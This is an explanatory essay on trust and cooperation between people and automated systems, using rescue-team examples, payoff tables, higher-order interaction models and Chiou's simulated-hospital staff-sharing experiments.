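Such responses also make the strain test possible, and the tables show why giving something up to help someone tends to build trust. In the radio example, a selfish pilot and a devoted one both pick the agreed channel, so the coordinator cannot tell which kind he is. In the crew example, a scheduler concerned only with this week's results would keep the crew, so lending it is evidence that the scheduler also cares about something else.

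The strength of that evidence depends on when the help comes. Early in a long season, a selfish scheduler may lend in order to keep receiving crews later. In the last week it has no such reason to lend, so lending is much stronger evidence. The person also has to know what the other base gave up. If she thinks the crew would have sat idle there, she will see no sacrifice. And when a program lends a crew, the base it works for bears the loss, while the program itself gives up nothing. Some people may still credit the program. In Chiou's experiments with a simulated hospital, people who negotiated over staff with a program gave more to a generous program than to one that was not.

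### Responsivity

The relational model adds responsivity, or how well a machine adapts, to reliability. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee of the 2021 model) discuss how to measure responsivity and respond to the criticism that the relational view is too abstract to guide design. They reply that nobody can build or test a "worldview", but that responsivity is a quality of a particular system, so evaluators can turn it into items to score.

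They began with 15 known problems that might affect an operator's trust in a machine and grouped them under five criteria. Ability covers whether the machine has the information, time and equipment for its task, and whether it warns people when it does not. Being "human-centered" means that the machine should anticipate what the person needs and notice when she misses a signal. Collaboration requires a clear division of tasks. Contextualisation requires the machine to track changes in its surroundings and its own capabilities. Prioritisation means that the machine puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own goals.

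Prioritisation can easily conflict with the human-centred criterion. A scheduling program that served the whole rescue service would lend a crew to the other base on a day when its own base's manager wanted to keep it. The manager might well find the program unhelpful, even though it had prioritised correctly. A single score for responsivity could hide the difference between this program and one that pleased its manager at the other base's expense.

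Chiou and Jessica Lee checked the criteria by searching for studies that supported or contradicted them. The search returned 2,981 titles, and they selected 315 as highly relevant for full review. They reported substantial support for all five criteria and no gaps, though some narrower items were harder to support. This is a weak test, since a search for "adaptability" together with "trust" is likely to find work by researchers who already think the two are connected. An experiment could show whether the scores predict how people treat a machine. By September 2025, Lee, Chiou and colleagues were presenting work towards such an experiment in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (2025).

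Agreement with existing trust questionnaires would not be enough to validate a responsivity score. Chiou describes a rating table for AI that its developers adapted from nine standards for judging the work of intelligence analysts. Some of the standards, such as "visualization", are only loosely related to trust, yet the ratings correlated surprisingly well with accepted measures of it. A responsivity score could also correlate with those measures without measuring anything new. It would have to predict something that accuracy and ordinary trust ratings do not, such as whether people keep cooperating when their goals conflict with the machine's.

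### Where better-calibrated trust gains nothing

The older research mainly aimed at calibration, which means matching trust to what a machine can do. Chiou thinks calibration suits supervisory control, where a person monitors a machine and decides whether to accept what it does. The National Academies committee, drawing on the 2021 model, notes that even there calibration does not matter when the person's performance and the machine's are highly correlated.

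Suppose the coordinator and the search system each judge 100 images, and each gets 80 right. If they misjudge the same 20 images, she gets 80 right whether she follows the system or her own judgement. Knowing which images the system would misjudge would not help her, because she misjudges them too. If they misjudge entirely different images, that knowledge would let her get all 100 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four images, and she could get about 96 right.

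The most she can gain from knowing when to trust the system is therefore the number of images that it gets wrong and she gets right. For calibration to help, the designer has to make the system's mistakes different from hers, and a better display of its confidence will not do that. A form of calibration still matters if one of the two is more accurate overall. If the system gets 90 images right and its ten mistakes are all among her 20, she should always follow it. She needs to know that it is more accurate, but knowing which images it is likely to get wrong would not help her.

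The committee notes that people may be right to rely on a system that does a task worse than they would, because this frees their attention for something more important. If the system finds 75 of 100 images and the coordinator would find 80, she may still do better to leave the images to it and guide the helicopter through a storm. An observer who compared only their accuracy would conclude that she trusted the system too much.

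### Real payoffs are rarely so definite

Chiou acknowledges that the roles of people and automation are seldom as concrete as her two payoff tables suggest, and that a decision often contains many smaller ones with numerous interacting variables. She argues that the tables still capture an important difference, which is whether the agents' goals depend on each other in a way that may require an agent to give something up. An agent with several goals and limited resources has to put some goals before others. She therefore treats cooperation as a special case of coordination in which agents must reconcile their goals as well as arrange their actions.

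Her reply works better when the tables are used to check the exposure and improvement conditions than when they are used to calculate control or the threshold. To check the conditions, an analyst only has to rank the outcomes. The coordinator can say that a wrong gully is worse than an hour's delay without putting a number on either. The control formulas and the threshold require numerical payoffs, and comparing two people's payoffs is harder still. Razin and Feigh divide each person's payoffs by that person's most extreme one to make them comparable. But adding 100 to every payoff of the car's owner changes her scaled own control from −0.15 to −0.10, even though it doesn't change what she should do.

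A two-by-two table may also leave out the choice people make. Chiou draws on a study by Stephens and colleagues of how emergency departments deal with other hospital units under pressure. Some units pooled resources and others grabbed them in advance, much as one would expect from the crew table. But units could also cut back their dealings with the others because sharing did not seem worth the effort. A scheduler who stops answering requests from the other base has likewise made a third choice that is not in the table.

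Finally, the two agents may not be looking at the same table. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust an AI system that performs well because it acts on more information than they have. If the route system has data on a storm that the pilot cannot see, a sensible detour may look to him like a waste of fuel. He might conclude that the system puts the service's insurance costs before the hikers, even though it has the same goal he does. The committee recommends field studies, including anthropological ones, to help identify the many situations that may exist within one task environment. Such studies could reveal this kind of mismatch.

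## Theory of three or more agents: what pairs leave out

To describe a whole team with two-by-two tables, an analyst could draw one table for each pair of members. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ − n − 1 subsets of two or more members. Each agent is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ subsets in total, and the second formula subtracts the empty subset and the n subsets that contain a single agent.

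| Agents | Pairs | Subsets of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 |

The mountain rescue team has 11 such subsets: six pairs, four triads and the whole team. This count is only an upper limit on the number of places where a study of pairs could miss something. Eight people who each play chess by post against all the others also form 247 such subsets, but everything they do together happens in their 28 two-player games.

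The effects of the pairs in a group may not add up to the group's behaviour. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines a higher-order interaction as a coupling among three or more elements that does not break down into a sum of contributions from pairs. Physicists, ecologists and game theorists have all looked for such interactions, often without reading one another's work.

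### A third agent who changes the game

In a constructed example, two rescue bases, A and B, can each share a spare crew or keep it. A base that keeps its crew gets a payoff of 2 whatever the other does. A base that shares gets 4 if the other also shares and 0 if it doesn't.

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A keeps | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination problem, because the same outcome is best for both bases. Keeping is worth 2 to A whatever B does, while sharing is worth 4 if B also shares and 0 if it doesn't. So A should share if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to share.

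Now a regional office, C, starts awarding a weekly prize worth 3 to the base with more crews on standby. If both bases share or both keep, they tie and neither gets the prize. Only a base that keeps while the other shares wins it, so that base's payoff rises from 2 to 5.

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A keeps | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The coordination problem has become a prisoner's dilemma, because each base now does better by keeping, whatever the other does. With a smaller prize of 1, A should still share if it is more than 67% sure that B will share. With any prize above 2, A should keep even if it is certain that B will share.

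If an experimenter brought the two schedulers into a laboratory without the office, the experiment would study the situation in the first table. Someone who watched them at work without knowing about the prize might conclude that they had stopped trusting each other.

Once the analyst knows about the prize, they can write the second table and go back to studying two agents, as long as the office always follows the same rule. But studying A and C alone would not have supplied the missing number, because what C pays A for keeping its crew depends on B. Suppose a researcher saw the office pay 3 to a base that kept its crew and assumed that it paid this to every such base. In the resulting table, a base that keeps its crew always gets 5, so the dilemma disappears: both bases keep their crews and are better off than if they had shared.

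Levine and colleagues, ecologists whose work Pérez-Reche reviews, distinguish interaction chains from higher-order interactions. In a chain, one species affects another by changing the population of a third. In a higher-order interaction, a third species changes how the other two affect each other. The coordinator's story about the wrong gully reached the pilot through a chain, whereas the regional office's effect was higher-order because it changed what A and B could do to each other. Researchers can study a chain one link at a time, as long as what happens at one link doesn't change how the others work.

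### Any two of three can outvote the third

Three bases have to divide a day of helicopter time, worth 1 in total, by majority vote. Whatever division they choose, at least one pair of bases could both get more by voting together for a different one.

In any division of the whole day, some base C gets a share z greater than zero. The other two bases, A and B, form a majority, so they can vote to give C nothing and split z equally, which leaves each of them better off by z/2. Since this works for every division, none is stable. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on, and in this game it is empty.

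Suppose the bases start with a third each. A and B vote to take half each. C, left with nothing, offers B 0.6 and asks for 0.4, and B accepts. A then offers C an even split, which C prefers to 0.4. Each change benefits both bases that vote for it, and the bargaining can go on indefinitely.

Two bases would not have this problem, because neither could outvote the other, and one could gain only if the other voted to accept less. An experiment on bargaining in pairs therefore cannot show the instability that arises among three. It also leaves out a reason for A to distrust B. After A and B agree to take half each, B may break the agreement if C offers it more, even if nothing between A and B has changed.

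Any two of the bases A, B and C can secure the whole day, so a stable division would have to give each pair at least 1. The three pairs' shares would then total at least 3, but they total only 2 because each base belongs to two pairs. An analyst can work out the instability from the voting rule, but cannot find a stable division by adding up the facts about pairs.

Real bases don't renegotiate endlessly, because a deadline, a contract or embarrassment stops them. Programs that vote on the bases' behalf could also stop them. If two of the three bases use programs that back equal shares against any alternative, equal shares always win. If only one base uses such a program, the other two can outvote it and take half each. A test of one program with one person would not show how many such programs a group of three needs to keep equal shares.

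### Returning a refusal in a group

Withholding help to punish one member of a group also harms innocent members, as Peperkoorn and colleagues noted in triads, and this harm grows with the size of the group. Suppose that a base gives up 1 whenever it helps, and that its help is worth 3, shared equally among the other bases. In a pair, a partner who is refused help loses the full 3. In a group of four, the guilty base loses 1, but so does each of the two innocent bases. In a group of ten, the guilty base bears only a ninth of the loss, and the eight innocent bases may start refusing too.

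Accidents make this worse. If each base accidentally fails to help in 5% of weeks, at least one base fails in about 10% of weeks in a pair and about 40% of weeks in a group of ten. A rule of stopping after any failure would soon end the cooperation. A rule that overlooks one failure a week would let one base take help every week without ever giving any.

Larger groups are also less likely to consist entirely of cooperators. Suppose half of all bases help as long as everyone else does, and the rest never help. In a pair, a base of the first kind has a 1 in 2 chance of having a partner like itself. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are like it is 1 in 512.

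Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing Boyd and Richerson (1988), report that in models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless relatedness is very high. Relatedness helps because relatives tend to inherit the same strategy, so cooperators end up in the same groups more often than they would by chance. The limit concerns strategies that spread by reproduction, so it doesn't imply that a team of eleven engineers with contracts and a manager will fail to cooperate.

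People can also punish the individual. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) starts from evidence that people punish those who don't cooperate even in encounters that will not be repeated. A sanction aimed at one member falls entirely on the guilty party, as in a pair. Much therefore depends on whether members can choose whom they help. Bases that lend crews to one another can refuse to lend only to the base that let them down, so a researcher can treat the group's reciprocity as a set of pairs. Bases that pay for a shared radio mast cannot single out one base, because a base that stops paying weakens the signal for everyone.

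Recent models of evolving populations differ on whether interacting in groups harms cooperation. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) reports that group interactions in its model can offset the harm that having many neighbours does to cooperation. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025), cooperation increased when behaviour in groups of one size more strongly influenced behaviour in groups of another, and when the groups overlapped more. But *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) found that group interactions can help or hinder cooperation, and that the share of interactions that take place in groups can create two stable outcomes, one of which is general defection. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) reports that mixing two group sizes allows more varied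 outcomes than either size alone.

Pérez-Reche has criticised two earlier studies of this kind. Guo and colleagues wrote that no game between pairs could reproduce the mixture of strategies in their model, but they compared it with only one model of pairs. Civilini and colleagues found a sudden jump to cooperation, which many models without group payoffs can also produce. The models are good evidence that payoffs to groups can change how much cooperation evolves, but showing that pairs could not have done the same would require ruling out a much wider range of alternatives.

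### When trust can pass from one agent to another

Third parties can also support cooperation by spreading word of how an agent has behaved. In the crew-lending game, a selfish base that will never meet the same partner again has no reason to lend. Suppose it has a new partner each week, and partners lend unless they have heard that the base keeps its crews. A base that always keeps gets 4 from a partner who has not heard and 1 from a partner who has. If a fraction h of partners have heard, it averages 4 − 3h, while a base that always lends gets 3. Lending gives the higher average once more than a third of partners know the base's record. Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation without repeated meetings, but an experiment with one isolated pair has no third party to spread the news.

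News of this kind is useful only if people are right to act on it. Open Measure's *Trust Transitivity (Dictionary Entry)* quotes a definition under which trust is not transitive, meaning that A's trust in B and B's trust in C are not always enough for A to trust C. People can still pass trust along under this definition, as when someone asks a friend about a plumber, but trust in a person is separate from trust in that person's recommendations. A contributor to the forum discussion *Scaling Networks of Trust* makes the same distinction from experience, and suggests that some people are "too naive to lie, but also too naive to spot a liar".

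Suppose the rescue service's duty officer has never used the search system, but trusts the coordinator, who does trust it. Her trust is a good reason for his if several things are true:

- She can tell a good system from a bad one.
- She has used this one for the kind of search he has in mind.
- She tells him what she found, and nobody has replaced the software since.
- A mistake that she could live with would not be a disaster for him.

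Her honesty helps with only part of this list. Suppose the officer starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be good or bad. If the coordinator approves 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, her approval should raise his confidence that it is good to 82%. If she approves every system she tries, his confidence should stay at 50%, however sincere she is.

A second recommendation raises a problem that two-agent models cannot solve. The pilot, who is as good a judge as the coordinator, also approves of the system. If he tested it himself and his mistakes are unrelated to hers, the officer's confidence should rise to 95%. If he is only repeating what she told him, it should stay at 82%. Even if the officer knows exactly how reliable each of them is, he can't tell which figure is right without knowing how their opinions are related, and he can't learn that by dealing with each of them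 separately. Models of trust propagation, which calculate how trust spreads through a network, face the same difficulty.

Trust can also spread to agents that nobody chose to trust. *Why isn't trust transitive?* describes cases where B can in effect add to the set of things A trusts. The pilot may trust the route system after a year of good flight plans. If the manufacturer then connects that system to the search system, he depends on the search system too, perhaps without hearing about the change.

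Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, approaches such cases from computer security, where trust is usually treated as a substitute for certain knowledge, so the less users have to trust, the better. Christianson calls involuntary transitivity corrosive because people lose control of the risks they face or never learn about them. Calibration does not remove this danger, since the pilot's trust may match the route system's record perfectly and still be a poor guide to what he depends on now.

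Even so, pairs may be able to build up trust across a small group. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* describes such communities as interlocking pairs that approach an ideal in which trust is mutual, transitive and "Euclidean". Euclidean means that if the coordinator trusts both the pilot and the duty officer, those two trust each other. Few communities come close to this ideal, according to the same work, and those that do tend to have between three and fifteen members. Many human-AI teams are that size, but a small team doesn't necessarily meet the ideal. The coordinator may trust both the pilot and the search system for years while the pilot still distrusts the system.

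### Separating the trusting person from the trustworthy partner

If the coordinator rates her trust in the search system 7 out of 7, she may be a trusting person, the system may be one that everybody trusts, or the two may suit each other unusually well. One pair is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and all three may be true at once.

Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, describes a model that separates them. It treats the trust that person i places in partner j as a sum:

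trust of i in j = average + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + relationship effect of i with j

The actor effect is how much someone tends to trust partners in general. The partner effect is how much others tend to trust a particular partner. The relationship effect is the part of one person's trust in a particular partner that the other two effects don't explain. Estimating these effects requires people who each deal with several partners. *Social Relations Model*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two such designs. In a round-robin design, every member of a group rates every other member. In a block design, the researcher divides the group into subgroups, and members rate only people outside their own subgroup.

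A block design suits studies of people and machines because the people can rate the machines without the machines having to rate them. In an invented example, three people each rate three systems from 1 to 7.

| | Search system | Route system | Weather system | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pilot | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Duty officer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| System's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

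The overall average is 4. The coordinator's average is one point higher, so her actor effect is +1, and the search system's partner effect is also +1. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of 6. She gave the search system 7, which leaves a relationship effect of +1.

Four of the nine scores are exactly 4, each for a different reason. The pilot is an average rater, but he gave the search system 4 because he likes this popular system less than others do. The duty officer also gave it 4, because he trusts all the systems less but this one is popular. The coordinator gave the weather system 4 because she is trusting but the system is unpopular. She would have given the route system 5 instead of 4 if she did not have a particular doubt about it. A researcher who studied only these four pairs, each by itself, would have found no difference between them.

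Recruiting more separate pairs does not separate a person's effect from their partner's, because each person still has only one partner. The lecture notes *Dyadic Designs* describe this as the standard design for studying dyads. Experiments with machines avoid part of the problem, because every participant can work with the same program. If the researcher randomly assigns people to one of two programs, the difference in average trust is a fair estimate of the difference between the programs. But someone who gave a high score might be trusting in general or might get on well with that particular program, and the researcher could tell which only by having the same person work with a second program.

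Overlapping pairs can therefore partly repair this omission. Researchers need repeated ratings, because one rating of each system cannot separate a lasting relationship effect from a passing mood. Kenny also presents the model as one for dyadic data. It has no term for the coordinator trusting the search system less while the pilot is watching. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure her trust both with and without him in the room.

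### Independent in pairs, fixed as a triple

Sometimes what three agents do together can't be detected even from perfect measurements of every pair. Suppose the coordinator and the pilot each toss a coin to choose between the north gully and the south gully. A program launches a reserve drone if they choose different gullies and keeps it on the ground if they choose the same one. The four possible cases are equally likely.

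| Coordinator | Pilot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | Stays |
| North | South | Launches |
| South | North | Launches |
| South | South | Stays |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible combinations exactly once. The coordinator's choice therefore doesn't help to predict the pilot's, and neither choice alone helps to predict what the drone will do. But any two of the three determine the third. Pérez-Reche uses the same pattern, written in zeros and ones, to show that three variables can depend on one another even when every pair is independent.

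If the program decided whether to launch the drone by tossing a third coin, every pair of columns would have the same distribution as under the rule. No statistic about pairs, or sum of such statistics, could therefore distinguish the rule from a coin toss.

An experimenter who controlled the choices could do better, but only by tracking all three agents. If the pilot always goes north, the drone launches whenever the coordinator picks south, and if he always goes south, it launches whenever she picks north. Two laboratories that fixed the pilot's choice differently and studied only the coordinator and the drone would therefore publish opposite results, each correct for its own setup.

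This is an extreme case. *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) concludes that this pattern and its reverse are the only ways for three two-valued variables to interact purely as a triple. In practice, the pairs usually show some trace of the interaction. For example, if the coordinator picks north 60% of the time, the drone launches 60% of the time when the pilot goes south and 40% of the time when he goes north. A researcher who looked only at the pilot and the drone would find this real correlation and might wrongly conclude that the program was slightly more willing to support him in the south.

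Even data on all three agents may not be enough if the researcher summarizes them with the wrong measure. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016) constructs two patterns in which each of three agents holds two bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). In the first pattern, each pair of agents has one bit in common. In the second, all three share the same bit, and their other bits follow the drone rule. In both patterns, any two agents share exactly one bit of information. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) notes that almost all the usual measures of information give the two patterns the same score. It describes a measure of three-way interaction that is zero for the first pattern and negative for the second.

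### When the influence of a group adds up

How people respond to several others at once often determines whether a model of pairs is enough. Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026), in *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, studied models in which each person holds one of two opinions and may switch after looking at a group. The chance of switching depends on the share of the group that disagrees with them. They proved that a model of pairs can reproduce every such model exactly, if the weight of each link between two people may vary.

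Suppose the pilot has three colleagues. Under a linear rule, his chance of changing his mind equals the share of colleagues who disagree with him. Under a squared rule, it equals that share multiplied by itself.

| Colleagues who disagree | Linear: chance of switching | Linear: weight of each | Squared: chance of switching | Squared: weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
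| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Under the linear rule, each colleague who disagrees with the pilot adds a third to the chance that the pilot switches opinion, whatever the others think. This is equivalent to the pilot copying the opinion of one colleague picked at random, so the colleagues' total influence is the sum of their pairwise influences. Under the squared rule, the coordinator's opinion has a weight of 1/9 if she alone disagrees with the pilot, but 1/3 if the other two agree with her. One can still draw the model as links between pairs, but the strength of each link depends on what everyone else thinks at that moment.

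A study with a single colleague could not distinguish the two rules, because that colleague either agrees or disagrees, so the share is 0 or 1 and both rules predict the same behaviour. Llabrés and colleagues note that the same holds for any rule under which nobody switches when all agree and everybody switches when all disagree. Even if many experiments with pairs fit the linear rule perfectly, they would therefore give no reason to expect it in a team of four.

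A diagram of who works with whom can leave out the same kind of difference. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) compares a single group of four with four overlapping groups of three. Both give the same diagram, in which lines join all six pairs. Suppose the pilot takes off once everyone else in at least one of his groups approves. The coordinator and the search system approve, but the route system does not. The pilot stays on the ground in the single group of four, because he needs all three approvals, but takes off in the overlapping groups, because he and the two that approve make up one of the groups.

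Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much such cases matter. Peixoto and colleagues claim that ordinary diagrams of pairs are "maximally expressive", since one can attach any rule to each agent, including the pilot's. Rommens and colleagues agree that this works, but point out that it only moves the information about groups from the diagram to the rule. They prove that the smallest number of agents that must act jointly is the same in every exact description. *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics* (2026) finds the two positions compatible. Diagrams of pairs with unrestricted rules can reproduce the behaviour, while diagrams of groups show more of how it is organised. Neither position justifies drawing lines between pairs and then assuming that their effects add up.

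Some apparent group effects disappear when the model includes something that the agents share. Suppose several programs split the capacity of one data link equally. Program A has the whole link when it runs alone, and loses half of it if either B or C joins. Adding those two losses predicts that A will get nothing when both join, but it actually gets a third. Once the model includes the link, each program interacts only with the link, and the model no longer requires a special effect for three programs. Pérez-Reche describes the same solution for species that compete for food. In a human-AI team, the shared thing might be a supervisor's attention or a database that two systems both read.

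Pérez-Reche concludes that whether higher-order interactions are necessary depends on which simpler models a researcher will accept, what those models must reproduce and how closely. A model of pairs could be good enough to forecast how often a rescue team accepts rankings over a season, but it might fail to predict whether the pilot will take off tomorrow after two colleagues disagree.

Models based on pairs describe some real populations well. *Surges of collective human activity emerge from simple pairwise correlations* (2018) analysed human activity, including email, and found that correlations between pairs captured most of the collective pattern in every population it examined. Pérez-Reche reports that models of pairs work similarly well for groups of about ten nerve cells in the retina, but fail as the number of cells grows. In both cases the researchers measured the pairs while the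 rest of the population was present. This is a much better starting point than studying two people alone in a laboratory, because the data already include the others' effects on each pair.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for an effect of triples in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's proposals and learned only whether the total was too high or too low, so if they all reacted in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target. Riedl gave some groups plain instructions, others invented personalities, and a third set both personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl ran each version 200 times.

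For every three agents in a group, Riedl calculated how much information their current guesses gave about the group's next error, then subtracted the amount given by the most informative pair. Only the groups told to think about others settled into stable coordination, and in those groups the third agent added roughly no information. In groups with plain instructions the third agent added a little, which Riedl attributes to passing fluctuations because those groups' behaviour was not stable. The agents in the stable groups seem to have coordinated by each following the common signal. Riedl also found that alignment between agents and complementary contributions predicted success together, but neither did alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to test the common claim that a team of agents is more than the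 sum of its parts.

The task left little room for effects specific to triples. The agents could not see their teammates, so they could not warn one about another, and they all wanted the same total, so they had no reason to form a coalition. The games were also too short for finer measurements, so Riedl had to sort the guesses into two coarse categories, which could have hidden weaker effects.

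## Experiments with one person and one machine

An experimenter who pairs one person with one program can change how generous the program is, or the rules for dealing with it, and watch how the person responds. Chiou did both in 2016 using a simulated hospital. Her programs followed a few fixed rules and could not hold a conversation, so they are out of date as examples of AI. The participants' behaviour is of more lasting interest, because they had to decide when to help a partner whose reasoning they could not see.

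### Borrowing staff by asking

Each participant scheduled patients at one hospital while a program scheduled them at another. Some patients needed a doctor and a nurse, and the others needed a surgeon and a nurse. Each hospital had six rooms but started with only three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons, so filling every room required borrowing all of the other hospital's nurses. Each treatment took a minute, and a hospital turned new patients away once six were waiting.

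A trial lasted eight minutes, divided into five intervals. In one interval, eight patients arrived at the participant's hospital and two at the program's. In another, these numbers were reversed, and in the remaining three, each hospital received five. Anyone who knew this schedule would know to lend staff when their hospital was quiet and borrow them when it was busy, but participants did not know it. Chiou told them only to "treat as many patients as possible", and a coloured signal showed them roughly how full the other waiting room was.

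In her first two experiments, a scheduler could get extra staff only by asking, and the other side could refuse. Researchers call this negotiated exchange. Chiou wrote two versions of the program, which differed in how often they agreed to a request for staff they had available:

| Patients waiting at the program's hospital | High-cooperation program agrees | Low-cooperation program agrees |
|---|---|---|
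| 1–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% |

The two programs also differed in how they asked for staff. The high-cooperation program first checked that the participant had the right kind of staff to spare, while the low-cooperation program asked whenever it was short. Each request covered the participant's controls until they answered it, so even a pointless request took up their time.

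Seventy-two people took part. The rush came late in each trial for half of them and early for the other half. Chiou varied which program people played with first. Everyone played two trials with each program, so a difference in how they treated the two could not be due to one program having more generous partners.

In the late-rush group, participants agreed to 36% of the high-cooperation program's requests and 23% of the low-cooperation program's, counting only requests for staff they had. The programs agreed to 54% and 28% of the participants' requests, respectively. Participants were less generous than whichever program they were working with, but they were more generous to the high-cooperation program. In both groups, the two hospitals together treated slightly more patients with the high-cooperation program.

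Gratitude or trust could explain this, but so could spare capacity. A participant who has just borrowed two nurses has more slack, so she can lend a surgeon whatever she thinks of the program. Chiou acknowledges that her experiments cannot separate a social response from cooperation that the task induces.

Her measure of reciprocity was also hard to interpret, because a generous partner is harder to match. The measure compared the number of staff a participant sent during a trial with the number received. In the late-rush group, participants sent the high-cooperation program about 19% fewer staff than it sent them, and the low-cooperation program about 10% more. By this measure, they reciprocated only with the less generous partner. Yet someone who receives ten nurses and returns eight scores −20%, while someone who receives four and returns five scores +25%, even though the first person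 gave more.

Participants who faced an early rush concentrated on their own patients and were slow to ask for help. Their requests peaked at the end of the rush, while the late-rush group's peaked halfway through. The resulting backlog tied up staff just as the program's rush began. Yet these participants were no less willing to agree when the program asked them for something, so counting only their requests would have wrongly suggested that they had stopped cooperating. Chiou concluded that cooperation may have a proactive side and a responsive side, and that a heavy workload can damage one without the other.

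### Giving without being asked

Chiou's third experiment removed the requests. Either side could send staff at any time and the other side had to accept them, an arrangement known as reciprocal exchange. Earlier research on people had found that reciprocal exchange produces stronger trust than negotiation, much as one would expect from the strain test.

Fifty new participants, 25 with each program, played two trials with an early rush. Both programs now sent staff when the participant had run out of at least one kind. The high-cooperation program sent the missing kind, while the low-cooperation program picked at random from its spare staff. The high-cooperation program again had higher rates of giving, but it had fewer chances to give because it was more selective, so the two programs sent about the same number of staff overall.

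Chiou had expected the difference between the programs to matter more under this rule, but the joint score was almost the same with both. Participants sent the high-cooperation program 5–6% more staff than they received from it and the low-cooperation program 13–18% more, but the extra staff did not help. Many of them went back to the low-cooperation program during the participants' own rush, when participants should have kept them.

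Chiou traced much of this traffic to participants often putting a patient in a room with only one of the two staff the patient needed. This shortened the queue but used up spare staff, and the program was set to treat an empty staff pool as a sign of need. The low-cooperation program then sent a staff member at random, and participants who had no use for that person sent them back. Both sides were following reasonable rules, but the waste came from the interaction between the two rules, so testing the program without a person would not have revealed it.

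Participants also seemed not to notice when the high-cooperation program was considerate, which it did largely by not sending them staff they could not use. This restraint did not show on the screen, and a designer who wants it to build trust may have to make it visible. One participant described "a burden needing to deal with someone else" without being able to communicate.

### What the exchange rule changed

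Chiou compared the rules using the early-rush trials from both studies. Together, the two hospitals treated an average of 32.6 patients when staff moved by request and 36.0 when staff moved as gifts, an increase of about 10%. More staff moved between the hospitals under the gift rule, and participants sent them at better times. Chiou's explanation is that people no longer had to stop and ask for staff during a rush, and could attend to the other hospital once their own was quiet.

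One would expect the structure to change the flow of staff in this way. Under negotiation, a nurse could not move until somebody asked for her, and busy participants asked late. Under the gift rule, the program could send her before the participant thought to ask. This changed the decision situation, although the patients, rooms and starting staff stayed the same.

Chiou says the higher joint score is difficult to attribute to the exchange rule alone, because she also redesigned the interface and shortened the programs' delays. The earlier programs paused for eight seconds when assigning a patient or a member of staff, and the later ones paused for four seconds before each round of decisions. A faster program may treat more patients without any help, and those patients count towards the joint score. To isolate the rule's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the interface and delays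 the same and randomly assign people to ask or to give.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Chiou's test appears to count each person's two trials as separate observations, which exaggerates the evidence, but the gap would still be large if each person counted once. It is less certain how much the pairs gained by sharing. Chiou calculated that two flawless schedulers who never exchanged anyone could treat at most 37 patients, and the average pair treated slightly fewer under either rule. But real participants are slower than flawless ones, and she had no group of ordinary participants who worked without sharing.

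The experiments are probably better evidence about coordination than about cooperation in the strict sense. Chiou arranged the two rushes to minimise conflict between the hospitals, and the chart at the end of each trial showed participants the patients treated at both. Lending a nurse in a quiet spell meant some risk that she would not come back in time, but seldom much sacrifice. Chiou suggests an experiment in which both hospitals are busy at once, so that one can help the other only by turning away its own patients.

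She also warns against generalizing the results to other settings. Her participants were mostly young people from around one university, they worked for an hour, and no real patients depended on them. Trained staff might expect different things from the program. She adds that the results add little to what is known about cooperation in larger groups. In a hospital with a third scheduler, a participant could have compared what each neighbour sent, and a nurse who went to one neighbour would have been unavailable to the other.

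Comments after the third experiment suggest that trust in a partner's motives and trust in its ability are hard to distinguish even in a pair. About 13 participants commented on the program's ability. One feared the program would waste any staff they sent, so they gave priority to patients in their own hospital despite seeing that the other was full. The experiment's records would not show this reason, and the participant would seem merely ungenerous.

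### Predicting trust from the payoffs

Chiou varied the partner and the exchange rule. Razin and Feigh varied the payoffs to test how well interdependence theory's measures of control predict whether people will trust. They compared these measures with the subgame perfect equilibrium, which predicts how purely selfish players would act, and with rules by which people avoid inequality, return kindness or try to maximise the joint payoff.

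They also tested a trust index adapted from the work of John Gottman, a psychologist who studies couples. It equals one half plus the ratio of the trustor's own control to twice the partner's control. For the owner of the self-driving car described earlier, own control was −15 and partner control 35, so the index is 0.5 − 15/70, or about 0.29. Her own control favours trusting the car if the index is above one half and not trusting it if the index is below. Here it is below, so what the car can do for her has to outweigh her reluctance. The index does not include the probability that the car will work, so it describes how the payoffs affect her inclination to trust, not whether trusting is wise.

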